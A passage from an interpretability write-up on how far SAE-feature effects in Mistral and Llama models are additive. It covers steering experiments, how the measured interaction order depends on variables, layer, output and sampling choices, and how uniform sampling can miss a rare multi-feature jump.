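Adding all 120 pairs to the 16 individual effects improved the predictions in every setting. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. If an analyst used the predictions to choose the subset with the highest output, the average loss from choosing wrongly fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent of the output's range. Adding 120 randomly chosen third-order terms instead did worse than adding the pairs in all 18 settings, so the improvement was not just due to having more terms. These pairs describe how the rest of the network responds to the features, unlike PolySAE's interaction terms, which describe how features combine in an activation.

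Interactions were much stronger when Ma and colleagues steered a model with features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and added 1,024 combinations of them. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. The first-order residual was 0.64. Adding pairwise terms reduced it to 0.39 and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

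The results were less consistent within single subjects. Pairwise terms lowered the rank correlation in four of the 14 subjects, including law and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a few borderline answers could change the accuracy in ways that look like high-order interactions. Averaging over more questions smooths out some of these changes.

The size of an intervention also affects how much interaction is measured. In the feature-removal experiments, removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings. A smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so weak enough interventions will make almost any variables look additive.

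Residuals also tended to fall with depth. For copying in Mistral, the median was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24. The median fell between the earliest and latest sampled layers in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. The rotated directions also showed a decrease in eight of nine comparisons, so the trend alone does not show that later features are better variables. Part of it must come from the fact that fewer layers remain to combine the features. Still, the SAE features had a lower residual than the rotations at every layer tested.

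### What a claim of low order must state

Changing any of five choices can change the measured order or residual:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Variables (verb agreement, Mistral) | SAE features: residual 0.022 | Rotated directions: 0.120 |
| Location (copying, Mistral) | Layer 8: residual 0.177 | Layer 24: 0.020 |
| Output (Llama, layer 21) | Verb form: residual 0.019 | Pronoun: 0.109 |
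| Distribution over on/off states (AND of three bits) | Each on with probability 0.5: residual 0.57 | Probability 0.1: 0.97 |
| Tolerated error (HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences) | 40 per cent: order 2 is enough | 20 per cent: order 4 |

Choosing the variables includes deciding how many features to use, how to select them and what to hold fixed. Choosing the distribution includes deciding which prompts to use and what "off" means, since masking a word, removing a feature and removing half of a feature are different interventions. Choosing the output includes choosing its scale, such as a probability or its logarithm.

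A complete claim based on Ma and colleagues' results might be that, in Mistral-7B at layer 24, the score difference between the right and wrong verb forms is additive in the 16 most active SAE features, with an error of about 2 per cent of the variance on the median prompt, when one keeps or removes each feature with probability one half. Without these conditions, "Mistral's features interact at low order" could be true or false depending on which conditions the reader assumes.

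Even a complete claim about interaction order can miss a dangerous combination of features. Suppose an output is additive in 16 features with a standard deviation of 1, except that it jumps by 3 when ten particular features are all on. If subsets are drawn uniformly, the jump occurs in one of every 1,024 on average, so the first-order residual is below 1 per cent, and a sample of 384 subsets has a 69 per cent chance of missing the jump entirely. But all 16 features are on in the original activation, so the jump occurs every time the model processes that prompt normally. If each feature were kept with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the jump would occur in about 35 per cent of subsets. An analyst looking for such triggers therefore needs to sample near the states that real inputs produce, even if uniform sampling gives a simpler expansion.
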